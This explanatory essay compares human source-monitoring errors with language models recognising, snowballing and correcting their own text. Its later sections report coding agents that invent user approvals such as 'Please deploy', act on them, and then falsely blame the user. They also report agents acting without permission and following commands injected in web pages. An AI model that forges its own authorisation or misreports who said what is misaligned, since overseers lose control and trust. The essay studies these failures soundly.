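When the context included the request and the article, perplexity distinguished a model's own summaries from human ones almost as well as the activations did. Without them, perplexity was useless for the Llama models and misleading for Ministral, because the human summaries were more predictable to it than its own. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that Ministral may have been trained on some of the BBC's text.

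The comparison favours the activations, because the classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples, while perplexity is a single number that requires no training. More importantly, every summary that was not the model's own came from the BBC, so the classifier may have learned to recognize AI-written text or the BBC's house style rather than anything particular to one model.

### Why the answer can be wrong when the activations differ

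In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) included text by other models and compared Qwen3-8B's activations with its answers. They showed it one text at a time and asked whether the model had written it. They also took the final-layer activations at the last token and found the 64 main directions in which these varied, separately for the model's own texts and for texts from another source. A program then assigned each new text to the source whose directions better matched its activations.

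Finally, the program pushed the activations strongly towards the answer it had chosen, so that the model gave that answer. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B was right before and after this change.

| Own text compared with text by | Unedited answer | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 99.5% |
| ChatGPT | 33% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 47% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 66% |

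The edited answers show that the model's activations contained information about authorship that its unedited answers did not reflect. They do not show that the model had learned to recognize itself, because the program identified the author and the model only output the result. The table also supports the doubt about the BBC summaries, since a model's text was far easier to distinguish from a person's than from another small model's.

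Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to information lost when the model converts its final activations into probabilities for words. This cannot be quite right as a general account. The conversion turns a few thousand numbers into more than a hundred thousand probabilities, which together can preserve nearly everything. But a yes-or-no answer uses very little of that information:

ln(*P*(yes) ÷ *P*(no)) = (*w*_yes − *w*_no) · *h* + (*b*_yes − *b*_no)

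Here *h* is the final activations, and the *w*'s and *b*'s are the weights and constants for the two words. Suppose *h* had only two numbers, (2, 5) for the model's own texts and (2, 1) for everyone else's. If the difference between the weights is (1, 0) and the constants are equal, the result is 2 in both cases. The model outputs the same answer for every text, even though the second number perfectly separates its own texts from the others.

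To answer correctly, the model must have learned to connect the difference in authorship to the word "yes". Ordinary training may do little to teach this connection, since few conversations depend on whether the model wrote a pasted text. A habit of denying authorship can also keep the difference from showing in the model's answers. GLM-4.6V-Flash had a similar gap when the role was marked. Its activations distinguished its own messages, but its answers did not.

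Training can teach a model to recognize its own writing. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models on a small set of texts labeled with the correct authorship. The models generally improved when the question was asked in other ways, and usually on other kinds of text, though results for code were weaker. The researchers then trained gpt-oss-20b to claim a Qwen model's writing as its own, and that also carried over to new tests. Such training seems to teach a model which style to call its own, even if the style is another model's.

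The training also affected judgments of quality. When gpt-oss-20b ranked answers by several models, it placed its own an average of 0.76 places higher after learning to recognize its own text. After learning to claim Qwen's text as its own, it placed Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. But Llama-3.1-8B usually ranked its own answers lower after training to recognize them.

### A trace of what the model was about to say

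When a model's reply is still in the conversation, the model may also be able to recognize it using its activations from just before the reply. In an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey had Claude models read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, then replaced the reply with a random word. The replacement was still in the assistant role, so the role marker couldn't show whether the model had produced it. A model that would otherwise disown the word could accept it if Lindsey had added the word's pattern to the model's earlier activations. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding an unrelated word's pattern did not produce the same acceptance, so the change did not come merely from disturbing the model. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network, and the model sometimes invented a reason why the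 word had occurred to it.

This is the closest parallel in these experiments to the records of cognitive operations that help people recognize their own ideas. In both cases, the evidence comes from what happened before the word appeared rather than from the word itself. A person who has worked on someone else's idea can mistake it for her own, and after someone planted the matching pattern, the model accepted as its own a word it had not chosen.

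The parallel is limited because a person's record comes from the work of producing the idea, while the model's activations before a word show only what it was likely to say. They fit an inserted word just as well if the model would have chosen that word itself. The planted patterns were also artificial, and Lindsey calls the abilities in the study "highly unreliable". The experiment does not establish how the model makes the comparison or whether it does so in ordinary use.

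A person may remember a week later how hard she worked on a story. When a model is given a story it wrote yesterday in a different conversation, it has no activations left from writing it, only those it computes while reading.

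## What happens when people and models build on what they made up?

Imagining an event can make people more confident that it happened to them, an effect psychologists call imagination inflation. Similarly, after a language model makes one false statement, it often produces others that support it, which researchers call snowballing. The causes seem to differ. A person who comes to believe in an imagined event has often forgotten where the idea came from, while a model's false statement is still in its context, correctly marked as its own.

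### Imagining a childhood event

In *Imagination inflation*, Garry, Manning and Loftus (1996) asked people how likely it was that certain events had happened to them as children, such as breaking a window with a hand or being rescued by a lifeguard. Participants rated each event from 1 to 8, where 4 or less meant that it probably had not happened. They later imagined some of the events, then rated all of them again.

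Among events that people had first rated as unlikely, ratings rose for 34 percent of those they had imagined and 25 percent of those they had not. Most ratings stayed the same in both groups. When ratings rose, the average increase was 3.0 points for imagined events and 2.5 points for the others.

A higher rating does not by itself show that someone has formed a false memory. Someone may become more confident that a lifeguard once rescued her without recalling anything about the rescue, just as people are certain that they were born but do not remember it. The researchers also had no record of the participants' childhoods, so imagining an event may have reminded some people of a real one.

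### Do the ratings just drift towards the average?

Pezdek and Eddy (2001), in an article also called *Imagination inflation*, argued that the ratings might have risen for a purely statistical reason, regression toward the mean. Suppose a person's rating of an event varies between 2 and 4 from day to day and averages 3. If researchers select the event because she rated it 2 on the first day, her second rating will be higher on average, even if nothing happens in between. Garry and colleagues chose events that most people would rate low and analyzed the ones with low first ratings, so some increase was to be expected.

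Pezdek and Eddy repeated the experiment and found, as this explanation predicts, that low ratings tended to rise and high ratings tended to fall, whether or not people had imagined the events.

Garry and a new group of co-workers replied that regression toward the mean does affect the ratings but should affect imagined and unimagined events equally. It can explain why ratings rose for 25 percent of the unimagined events, but not why they rose more often for the imagined ones. This argument answers the objection. Garry's group also found a difference in Pezdek and Eddy's own data, where low ratings rose by an average of 1.20 points after imagining and 0.76 points without it, but this adds little because the comparison covered only four events and barely passed a lenient statistical test.

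### Actions that people never performed

Researchers can avoid both problems by using actions they have watched people perform or not perform. In *Imagination inflation for action events*, Goff and Roediger (1998) read people simple instructions such as "Break the toothpick". Participants performed some of the actions, imagined performing others, and only heard the instructions for the rest. In a second session, ten minutes to two weeks later, they imagined some actions from the first session and some new ones, each one, three or five times.

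In the final test, participants had to say which actions had come up in the first session, and whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one. The more often they had imagined an action in the second session, the more often they wrongly remembered performing it in the first. This happened even with actions that had not come up in the first session. Regression toward the mean cannot explain this result, because they were not rating the same event twice and the researchers knew what each participant had done.

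Later experiments found the same effect. Thomas and Loftus (2002), in *Creating bizarre false memories through imagination*, tested 210 people with ordinary actions, such as flipping a coin, and odd ones, such as sitting on dice. Two weeks after imagining the actions, people falsely remembered performing both kinds, and the more times they had imagined an action, the more often they did so. In *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?* (2006), participants walked around a campus, performing some actions and imagining others. Imagining an action once was enough to make some of them recall, two weeks later, that they had performed it.

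Mistaking an imagined action for a performed one is an error of internal source monitoring. In three experiments reported in *Observation Inflation*, people sometimes made an internalizing error instead, remembering that they had performed an action they had only watched someone else perform.

Nichols and Loftus (2019), in *Who is susceptible in three false memory tasks?*, gave a large group of people three tests that produce false memories, including an imagination exercise. Susceptibility to one test did not predict susceptibility to the others, so people who make such errors do not simply have a bad memory for everything.

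### Source confusion or familiarity?

Imagination inflation has two main explanations. According to the source-confusion explanation, a person who imagines breaking a toothpick stores details such as the feel of the wood and the snap. Later she remembers the details but not that she made them up, so she takes them as signs of a real event, as the source monitoring framework would predict. According to the familiarity explanation, imagining an event makes it feel familiar, and she takes that feeling as evidence that it happened, even if she recalls no details.

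Source confusion and familiarity each have some support as explanations. People who add sensory details while imagining an action are more likely to remember performing it, which fits source confusion. But people also become more confident that a childhood event happened after explaining how it could have, or even after paraphrasing a description of it. Neither task requires a vivid picture, so these results fit familiarity better.

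Comparing age groups could in principle separate the explanations. Older people are worse than younger people at remembering sources but about as good at judging familiarity, so the effect should be larger in older people if source confusion causes it. Pezdek and Eddy compared students with people in their seventies and found no such difference.

That result seems to favour familiarity, but Garry's group pointed out a problem with the events. One was finding a ten-dollar bill in a parking lot at about age ten. For the older participants this would have been in 1933, when ten dollars was worth nearly 120 dollars in 2000 prices and parking lots were rare. They may have found the event too implausible to believe, which could have hidden a larger effect of imagining. Both explanations may be right, with familiarity mattering more for ratings of childhood events and source confusion more for memories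 of having done something.

### False claims in support of a false answer

Research on snowballing in language models began with chatbots that are now long out of date. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. They prepared 500 questions of each of three kinds:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (it always was)
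- whether a US senator had ever represented a certain state and attended a certain college (none had)
- whether a series of flights connects two cities, given a list of 12 flights (none did)

ChatGPT and GPT-4 each began more than 95 percent of their answers with "yes" or "no", choosing an answer before writing out any of the steps. ChatGPT answered about 40 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 about 17 percent.

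Every wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. In separate checks like this one, ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had made these claims to stay consistent with their first word, not because they lacked the knowledge. This is plausible, because in training text the sentence after "No, it is not prime" usually gives a reason. But every claim in the separate checks was false, so a model that answered "no" to everything would have scored 100 percent. Including some true claims would have shown how much of the 67 and 87 percent came from a tendency to answer "no".

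Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly reduced wrong answers, and they got every senator question right. But errors could still snowball when a step was wrong. In one flight problem, ChatGPT listed a flight that did not exist and then planned a route with it. Of the answers that GPT-4 still got wrong, about 95 percent contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

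### Does one false claim cause the next?

Three years later, Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied snowballing in long answers to open questions. The study used open-weight models from three families, all without reasoning, and a Claude model with web search to check each claim. The main comparison was between claims that followed a false claim and claims that followed a true one:

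relative risk = *P*(false | previous claim false) ÷ *P*(false | previous claim true)

In the Qwen3 family, this ratio rose steadily with size, from 1.08 in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 1.71 in one with 8 billion. The table also shows the absolute values. Its second and fourth rows are approximate values calculated from the other two.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| False after a true claim | 74% | 29% |
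| False after a false claim | 80% | 50% |
| Relative risk | 1.08 | 1.71 |
| Difference | 6 points | 21 points |

The larger model made fewer false claims in both situations. But a previous false claim was associated with a greater increase in false claims in the larger model, measured as either a ratio or a difference.

Chakrabarti estimated how the rate of false claims changes from the start of an answer to its end. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from about 11 percent to roughly 28 percent, an increase of 153 percent. For Qwen3-0.6B, it rose from 63 percent to roughly 72 percent, an increase of only 14 percent. The title *Reliability Scales Inversely* is easy to misread because the larger model's answers got worse faster but were still far more accurate at the end.

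False claims could also cluster because some topics are harder than others. A model that knows little about an obscure composer will get both the birthplace and the teachers wrong, without either error causing the other. To check this, Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both true and false claims, and the relative risk stayed above 1. This excludes the easiest and hardest topics but doesn't account for differences in difficulty within an answer, such as when it moves from the composer's famous works to their childhood.

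To test for a cause, Chakrabarti intervened while the models were writing. A stronger model from the same family read along and computed its own probability for each possible next token *x*. The disagreement between the two models is

*δ*(*x*) = ln *p*_model(*x*) − ln *p*_stronger(*x*)

For example, if a model gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.40 and the stronger model gives it 0.04, *δ* is ln(0.40/0.04), or about 2.3. Chakrabarti calls the variance of *δ* over the possible tokens "risk". This variance is high when the two models give similar probabilities to most of the likely tokens but very different probabilities to a few.

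Wherever the disagreement passed a threshold, the program replaced the model's probabilities with new ones:

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*_model(*x*) × exp(−*λ*(*δ*(*x*) − *μ*)² + *νδ*(*x*))

Here *μ* is the average disagreement, *λ* sets how strongly the formula lowers the probability of tokens with unusual disagreement, and *ν* keeps the average at *μ* while the variance falls. The change lowered the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 percent in six models from three families. Applying the change only between a false claim and the next claim prevented 21 to 60 percent of the false claims that would have come next.

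The effect is large, but the experiment does not isolate the influence of the model's earlier words. It left the first false claim in the context and changed how the model chose the words after it. The stronger model also helped determine which tokens became less likely, so some of its knowledge may have entered the answer even though the average disagreement stayed the same. The figures of 35 to 74 percent come from the setting that worked best for each model. A more direct test would replace the false claim with a true one, leave everything else unchanged, and compare what the model writes next.

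Chakrabarti also found that models show less doubt about false claims that follow other false claims. Doubt can be estimated with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled versions of a claim differ. In four Qwen3 models, it was 28 to 34 percent lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run. False claims that directly followed another were almost four times as common as first ones. Anyone using semantic entropy to find errors would therefore be more likely to miss those built on earlier errors.

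### The same error in two roles

Neither study compared a model's own errors with the same errors from someone else, so neither shows whether a model builds on a false claim because the claim is its own or because it builds on anything in its context. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting identical errors in different roles.

In the simplest example, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1. If the model's own reply starts with "The answer is 3", the model finishes the message without correcting the error. It replies that the answer is 2 if the same words are in the user's message instead. Its failure to correct the error in its own reply therefore cannot come from not knowing how to add.

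Tsui used 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school mathematics problems with an error inserted into the solution, and 448 harder problems with real errors made by language models. For each model, Tsui calculated what he calls the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − *P*(correct answer | error in model's reply) ÷ *P*(correct answer | error in user's message)

If a model reaches the correct answer 80 percent of the time when an error is in the user's message and 20 percent of the time when it is in the model's own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 75 percent. The average blind spot for 14 open-weight models without reasoning was 64.5 percent. For two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, it was 52.5 percent and 41.4 percent.

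These percentages do not measure how often models miss their own errors in ordinary use, because Tsui inserted the errors. He also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When he moved these into a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. For the rest, the models may have lacked the information needed to correct the error, or had it and failed to use it. Zhang and colleagues reported much higher figures, 67 and 87 percent, but they had chosen questions whose false claims were easy to check and had asked about each claim separately.

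The two versions also differ in where the error appears, not only in whose error it is. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to start a new reply, but when it is in the model's own reply, the model is mid-message, and it is natural to stop after "The answer is 3". Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate role from position and therefore describes the result as an effect of conversational role, not of authorship. Putting the error in a finished assistant message, followed by a neutral request from the user, would help separate role from position.

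### What does adding "Wait" change?

Tsui then added "Wait" after the error in the model's reply and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3 percent, which would take a blind spot of 64.5 percent to about 7 percent. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The table shows how often four models reached the correct answer after an error in their own reply, with a related reasoning model for comparison. For the Qwen3 models, the related model is the same model with reasoning switched on.

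| Model | No addition | With "Wait" | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

This test shows that the models could correct many errors they would otherwise have left alone. But every reply in it contained an error, so it does not show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

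"Wait" may work by making the model treat its own text as if someone else had written it. Tsui tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each problem, he compared the activations at the last token of the error when it was in the user's message and when it was in the model's reply. He averaged the differences to get a direction from the first case to the second. Moving the activations towards the user's end made both models correct more of their own errors, while a random change of the same size mostly had little effect. At the highest strength, Llama sometimes produced the marker for a new assistant message before correcting the error, as though it were replying to a user's message.

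"Wait" shifted the activations along this direction by only 0.09 units in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen. When Tsui shifted the activations directly, it took 1 to 3 units to get more corrections. The word must therefore work mainly in another way. Tsui suggests that models learn from ordinary text that "Wait" usually comes before someone reconsiders.

Training data may also explain why models seldom produce a word like "Wait" without help. Tsui counted such words, including "But" and "Hmm", in several datasets used to train chat models. At least half of the examples in the ordinary datasets contained none, while the median counts per example in two reasoning datasets were 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Almost none of these examples were about mathematics, but the model corrected more mathematical errors,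 so it probably learned a habit of checking rather than new facts.

Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot for errors in their own text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B corrected errors in its own replies slightly more often than errors in the user's messages on two of the three sets of problems. Generating text one token at a time therefore does not necessarily cause this blind spot.

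### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose that the blind spot does come from how errors spread during generation. They describe an error as a small disturbance in a model's activations and multiply together matrices that describe how each step passes the disturbance on:

*F* = *J*₁ × *J*₂ × … × *J*_T

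The spectral radius of *F*, written *ρ*, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If *ρ* is above 1, some disturbances grow each time the model applies *F*, and if it is below 1, they all eventually die out. After three rounds, a disturbance in the worst direction is about 2.2 times its original size if *ρ* = 1.31 and about half its original size if *ρ* = 0.81. Petrova and Vejsiu's main theorem is that a model has a blind spot if and only if *ρ* is at least 1.

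The proof treats an error from outside as a token and the model's own error as a disturbance in the activations. But in Tsui's experiments both errors are tokens with the same wording, and the model reads both from its context. An error that the model has sampled itself is also a token that it reads from its context. The theory therefore assumes a difference that is absent from the experiment it is meant to explain, and it ignores the role, which is how the two errors actually differ.

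The formula for each step has a similar problem. It calculates a token's activations by adding something to the previous token's activations. In a transformer, the design behind these language models, this kind of addition happens from layer to layer within a single token. Each new token starts from its own entry in the vocabulary and draws on earlier tokens through attention.

Petrova and Vejsiu also derive a condition for when a word such as "Wait" should work. They measure the strength of its effect on the activations by a number *κ* between 0 and 1, and state that the word triggers correction if and only if

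*κ* > (1 − *ρ*) ÷ (1 + *ρ*)

Under Petrova and Vejsiu's theorem, a blind spot exists only when *ρ* is at least 1. The right-hand side of their condition is then zero or negative, so any word with any effect would pass, including "the". They concede that the condition is empty in this range. To show that it explains Tsui's result, they use *ρ* = 0.95, but under their theorem there is no blind spot to remove at that value.

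The proof of this condition also gives the opposite inequality. It requires *ρ* + *κ*(1 + *ρ*) to be less than 1, so *κ* must be smaller than (1 − *ρ*) ÷ (1 + *ρ*). Petrova and Vejsiu then reverse the inequality with a verbal argument that does not follow from the calculation.

They report that two models trained on example answers had *ρ* above 1 and blind spots of more than 60 percent, while two reasoning models had *ρ* below 1 and blind spots under 10 percent. This pattern gives little reason to accept the theory, because the two pairs were trained differently and Tsui's results already suggest that training is the cause.

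### Losing a source and trusting it too much

Someone who only imagined breaking a toothpick but remembers doing it has misjudged where her memory came from. She would answer correctly if she remembered imagining it. Familiarity complicates this a little, because a person rating a childhood event may find it more believable after imagining it, even if she remembers doing so the week before. In Goff and Roediger's test, though, participants had to name the source and chose the wrong one.

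The blind spot cannot come from the same kind of mistake, because a model that mistook its own "The answer is 3" for the user's words would correct it as often as it corrects the user, leaving no blind spot. The models behaved differently in the two versions, so the text's role or position must have affected them. When Tsui pushed the activations towards the user's role, in effect encouraging an externalizing error, the models made more corrections.

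If the role is what matters, these models too readily continue from their own text without checking it. Snowballing could have the same cause, but the evidence is weaker, since neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chakrabarti put the false claims in another role. A model might have built on the claims just as readily if a user had written them.

People can also trust information too much while remembering where it came from. For example, a traveller may remember working out last night that her train leaves at 9:10, and so not check the timetable again. Similarly, a witness may trust a detail enough to repeat it, even though she knows she heard it from her partner.

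This difference affects what would help. A note that they had only imagined it would protect someone from falsely remembering that they broke a toothpick, but a clearer role marker would not help a model that already treats the text as its own, and might make it less likely to check. The word "Wait" helps without changing the apparent source, much as a reminder to look at the timetable would help the traveller.

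An experiment could test the same model for both source confusion and too much reliance on its own claims. Researchers would put a claim, sometimes true and sometimes false, in a finished message from either the assistant or the user. In one run they would ask the model who wrote the claim, and in another they would have it continue a task that depends on the claim. A model that names the right author but uses its own false claims more readily than the user's relies too heavily on its own claims. A model that names the wrong author has confused the source, however it uses the claim in the other run.

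## What source confusions occur when models are in use?

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have reported that it sometimes writes an instruction, carries it out and then says that the user gave it. The programmer Gareth Dwyer described two cases in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (January 2026). In the first, he asked the agent to preview an article he was writing and list the five worst typos. It listed five real typos, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." and published the article without fixing them. When Dwyer asked whether it had really done that, it answered "Ha, no that was your message!", fixed the typos and published the article again.

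In the second case, the agent had searched for cheap flights but missed some routes. It asked whether to try those again. The agent, not Dwyer, then wrote the reply "That's enough, thanks!" and added that "I" would check the Paris route by hand.

He saw the problem a few times in one day and then not again for months. In *Claude mixes up who said what* (April 2026), he collected cases from other people. One agent wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive AI processor, and claimed that its user had said it. Another, working for a programmer who goes by nathell, asked "Shall I commit this progress?", meaning whether to save its changes to the project's history. It then answered the question itself and treated that answer as nathell's approval.

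### When the user's word is permission

Dwyer argues that this is a different kind of error from a hallucination. If an agent invents a flight, someone can check it against the airline's timetable. The words "Please deploy" really are in the conversation, but the agent is wrong about who wrote them, and a request makes no claim about the world to check. The agent's later reply, "that was your message", is an ordinary false statement, so the two kinds of error can occur together.

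The difference matters because, as Ye and colleagues point out, people use the user role to approve consequential actions. Dwyer's agent in effect approved its own plan by making an externalizing error, like the agent in the shared folder that took its own "The file can be deleted" for the user's words.

Many readers told Dwyer that he should not have given the agent so much access. He had switched off Claude Code's permission prompts. Leaving them on might have prevented the deployment, but the agent could still have attributed the sentence to him.

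Agents also act without permission when they have not confused any sources. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "with your approval, I will proceed" and ran the command in the same turn. It assumed the user would agree but did not attribute any words to the user.

### Three explanations

Dwyer at first thought that the software around the model was labeling some of the model's text as the user's. If so, the model was correctly reading a wrong role marker, which would explain why the agent so confidently attributed the message to Dwyer. Anthropic has fixed a similar fault in Claude Code, which treated scheduled tasks as keyboard input and so allowed them to approve a pending action.

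Dwyer suspected that the software was mislabelling the model's reasoning, but "That's enough, thanks!" reads much more like a user's reply than reasoning. He became less sure after readers reported similar problems with other software and models. The problem also seemed to occur more often in conversations close to the maximum length a model can process.

A model may also write the user's side of the conversation. Chat models have learned from much dialogue and can produce both sides of it. In *What Claude saw below*, Claude's replies to an open-ended prompt included a made-up request from a user and a conversation between "Human" and "Assistant".

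Two of the reports suggest that this is likely to happen when the software runs the model again at a point where the natural next text is the user's answer. In *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one user describes an agent that asked whether it should commit its changes. When a notice arrived that a background task had finished, the agent wrote "Yes, please commit." In nathell's session, too, several background commands had finished just before the agent answered itself. Anthropic seems to have noticed this pattern, because Claude Code's notices about finished background tasks now state that no human has given input. The change is meant to keep the agent from acting on approvals it has made up.

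This explains where the sentence comes from, but not why the agent obeys it. The third explanation is that the model mistakes text correctly labeled as its own for the user's, perhaps because it sounds like a user. Ye and colleagues list such reports as examples of role confusion, but they do not analyze the sessions. The second and third explanations fit together, because a model that writes in a user's style produces the kind of text it is likely to misattribute.

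Alternatively, the agent may not have attributed the sentence to Dwyer until he asked about it. A deployment is a likely continuation of "Please deploy" no matter who wrote it, and the model could have produced "that was your message" afterwards as an excuse.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion worries that training could teach agents to invent user messages that give them permission. Training rewards agents for finishing tasks and for following instructions, and these goals sometimes conflict. An agent that invents a message saying it may skip a test no longer faces a conflict. Nobody has shown that training produces this habit, but it would be worth checking whether invented messages tend to permit what the agent was already inclined to do.

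### What a log would show

The best evidence would be the exact sequence of tokens the model read before publishing the article, and a record of what the model sampled and what Dwyer typed. In all three explanations, the model sampled the words and Dwyer typed nothing, but the explanations differ in which role marker came last before "Please deploy".

| Explanation | Role in the last marker | What produced that marker |
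|---|---|---|
| The software filed the model's text wrongly | user | the software |
| The model opened a user turn of its own | user | the model |
| The model wrote the sentence in its own message and misread it | assistant | either |

If the model wrote only an imitation of a user marker, such as the word "Human:", the last genuine marker would still be the assistant's, so the case would belong in the third row.

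Claude Code's saved history is a poor substitute for such a log. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) examines 17,305 entries with the role "user" from 88 conversations and estimates that people typed only about 13 percent of them. Nearly all the rest are tool results, which Anthropic's API sends in the user role with a separate label. Several hundred contain reminders from the software. Until May 2026, Claude models did not accept system messages in the middle of a conversation, according to LiteLLM's *bedrock invoke prompt caching incident*, so developers could not give reminders the system role there. The "user" label therefore doesn't show that a person typed an entry, and finding it on text that no person typed doesn't show that the software made a mistake.

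Even a complete log would not show whether the agent took the sentence for permission. A researcher could test this by running the model many times from the same point, with the sentence in the agent's message, in a genuine user message, or left out. If the agent deployed about as often when the sentence was in its own message as when it was in the user's, and rarely when it was missing, the agent would be treating its own words as having the same authority as the user's.

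### Similar cases in other products

Staff at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, have confirmed a case in which the software and the model were both at fault. In the forum thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query* (May 2026), a customer using Claude Opus 4.7 reported that the agent offered options A, B and C, and that a message saying "I choose B" in Chinese then appeared. The message had a date and the tags that Cursor puts around users' messages. The customer had not sent it, but the agent responded to it.

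A staff member identified two faults. The software sometimes sent the model a notice that its reply had been interrupted and should be continued, even when the reply was complete. The model also sometimes copied the tags for user messages into its own output, where they looked like the start of a real message. Together these faults produced a loop that used up much of the customer's quota. Cursor later reported that false interruption notices were much less common in newer versions, but that it was still working on the invented user messages.

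Cursor's case and Dwyer's both involved Claude models, and there is less evidence about other companies' models. In *Bug Loop with Gemini Model*, users of Google's coding software complain that Gemini keeps replying to its own messages when nobody has written anything new. Google's staff passed the complaint on for investigation. The model may be mistaking its messages for the user's, or the software may be failing to stop it.

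### Which sources get confused with which?

Agents can also attribute their own text to a tool. In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh*t Up*, Claude warned its user that it had found a suspicious instruction in some files. When the user asked whether the instruction was real, Claude searched the files, didn't find it and admitted that it had made the text up. This case is close to an ordinary invented fact, because the text may not have existed anywhere before Claude claimed to have read it.

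The table also includes confusions that researchers have produced in tests. Ye and colleagues got models to treat imitation reasoning placed in user messages and tool results as their own. They also got models to follow commands in web pages as if the user had given them.

| True source | Taken for the model's own | Taken for the user's | Taken for the system's | Taken for a tool's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
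| Model | – | "Please deploy" (Dwyer) | | Suspicious instruction "found" in files |
| User | Imitation reasoning in a user message (test) | – | | |
| System | | Cursor's false notice of an interruption | – | |
| Tool | Imitation reasoning in a tool result (test) | Command in a web page (test) | | – |

The table includes Cursor's notice because it came from the software but appeared as a user message, so the model may have read the role correctly. A confusion may still happen even if its cell is empty. People are more likely to notice when an agent mistakes something for the user's words, because that changes what the agent does, than when, for example, it credits a tool with something the user said.

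### Denying one's own text

A model can also deny having written text that it wrote and that is still in its context. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* measured this by having models answer "me" or "not me" about earlier assistant messages. The results depended heavily on the kind of text. When the conversation was about simple preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, Claude Opus 4.5 never disowned an answer it had given. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to almost all the messages from a set of programming tasks, including most of those from tasks it had completed successfully.

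In another test, researchers replaced some assistant messages in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models how likely it was that someone had tampered with each message. Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its denials in the programming tasks therefore look more like a strong tendency to answer "not me" than a general inability to tell its own text from other writers', although the two tests used different material.

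Other cues affected the answers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim programming work as their own when it had succeeded than when it had failed. At one point the testing software added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign of who had written the messages. Removing the tags changed how Opus 4.5 attributed them.

These rates come from asking models a question that invites suspicion, so they are weak evidence of how often models deny their own words without being asked. Warning models beforehand that someone might have inserted text made them disown more of their genuine messages. When researchers only asked models to continue a conversation, the models almost never objected to a replaced message.

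Ye and colleagues write that many models, when asked, also deny having produced reasoning that is still in their context and shaping their answer. They suggest that this is because training rewards models for using their reasoning but never for reporting it. DeepSeek V4 and some Claude models, by contrast, can quote their reasoning in full. Ye and colleagues also think that recent models resist imitation reasoning mostly by learning to discount reasoning that doesn't sound like theirs. If so, these models might sometimes reject their own reasoning when its style is unusual.

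### Text that is no longer there

A model that says it cannot see its earlier reasoning is right if the software has deleted that reasoning, and whether it does so can vary by model. According to Anthropic's documentation, its API removes reasoning from earlier turns for older Claude models and all Haiku models, but keeps it by default starting with Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

An application can also remove reasoning, so the default does not settle the matter either. A LessWrong user, posting alongside *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, had Opus 4.8 solve a problem in its reasoning and asked for the solution in the next turn. The model said it could not retrieve the solution. The user took this as a sign that Claude Code discards reasoning between turns, but acknowledged that the model might just have been giving the expected answer.

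Software can also delete text by mistake. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it clear reasoning on every later turn as well, according to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic writes that Claude kept working "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen" its actions. To a user, this could look like a model disowning its decisions. The bug cannot explain Dwyer's first two cases, which happened in January, before the change.

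### How common are these errors?

Individual reports show that an error can happen, but not how often it does. Nobody knows how many sessions went normally, and as Dwyer notes, people may notice the problem only when an agent gives itself permission to do something bad. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) examines 30 episodes, taken from public reports about three products, in which coding agents went beyond what people expected. In 16, people noticed only after damage had occurred. Yan warns against using these counts to estimate frequency or compare products, because the cases were chosen for being well documented.

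Yan grades the evidence for what caused each episode on four levels: the reporter's account alone, a reproduction by someone else, confirmation in the source code, and confirmation by the product's maintainers. By that standard, the Cursor case has the best evidence here. Dwyer's two cases rest on his own account and screenshots, which are good evidence of what appeared on the screen but not of what caused it.

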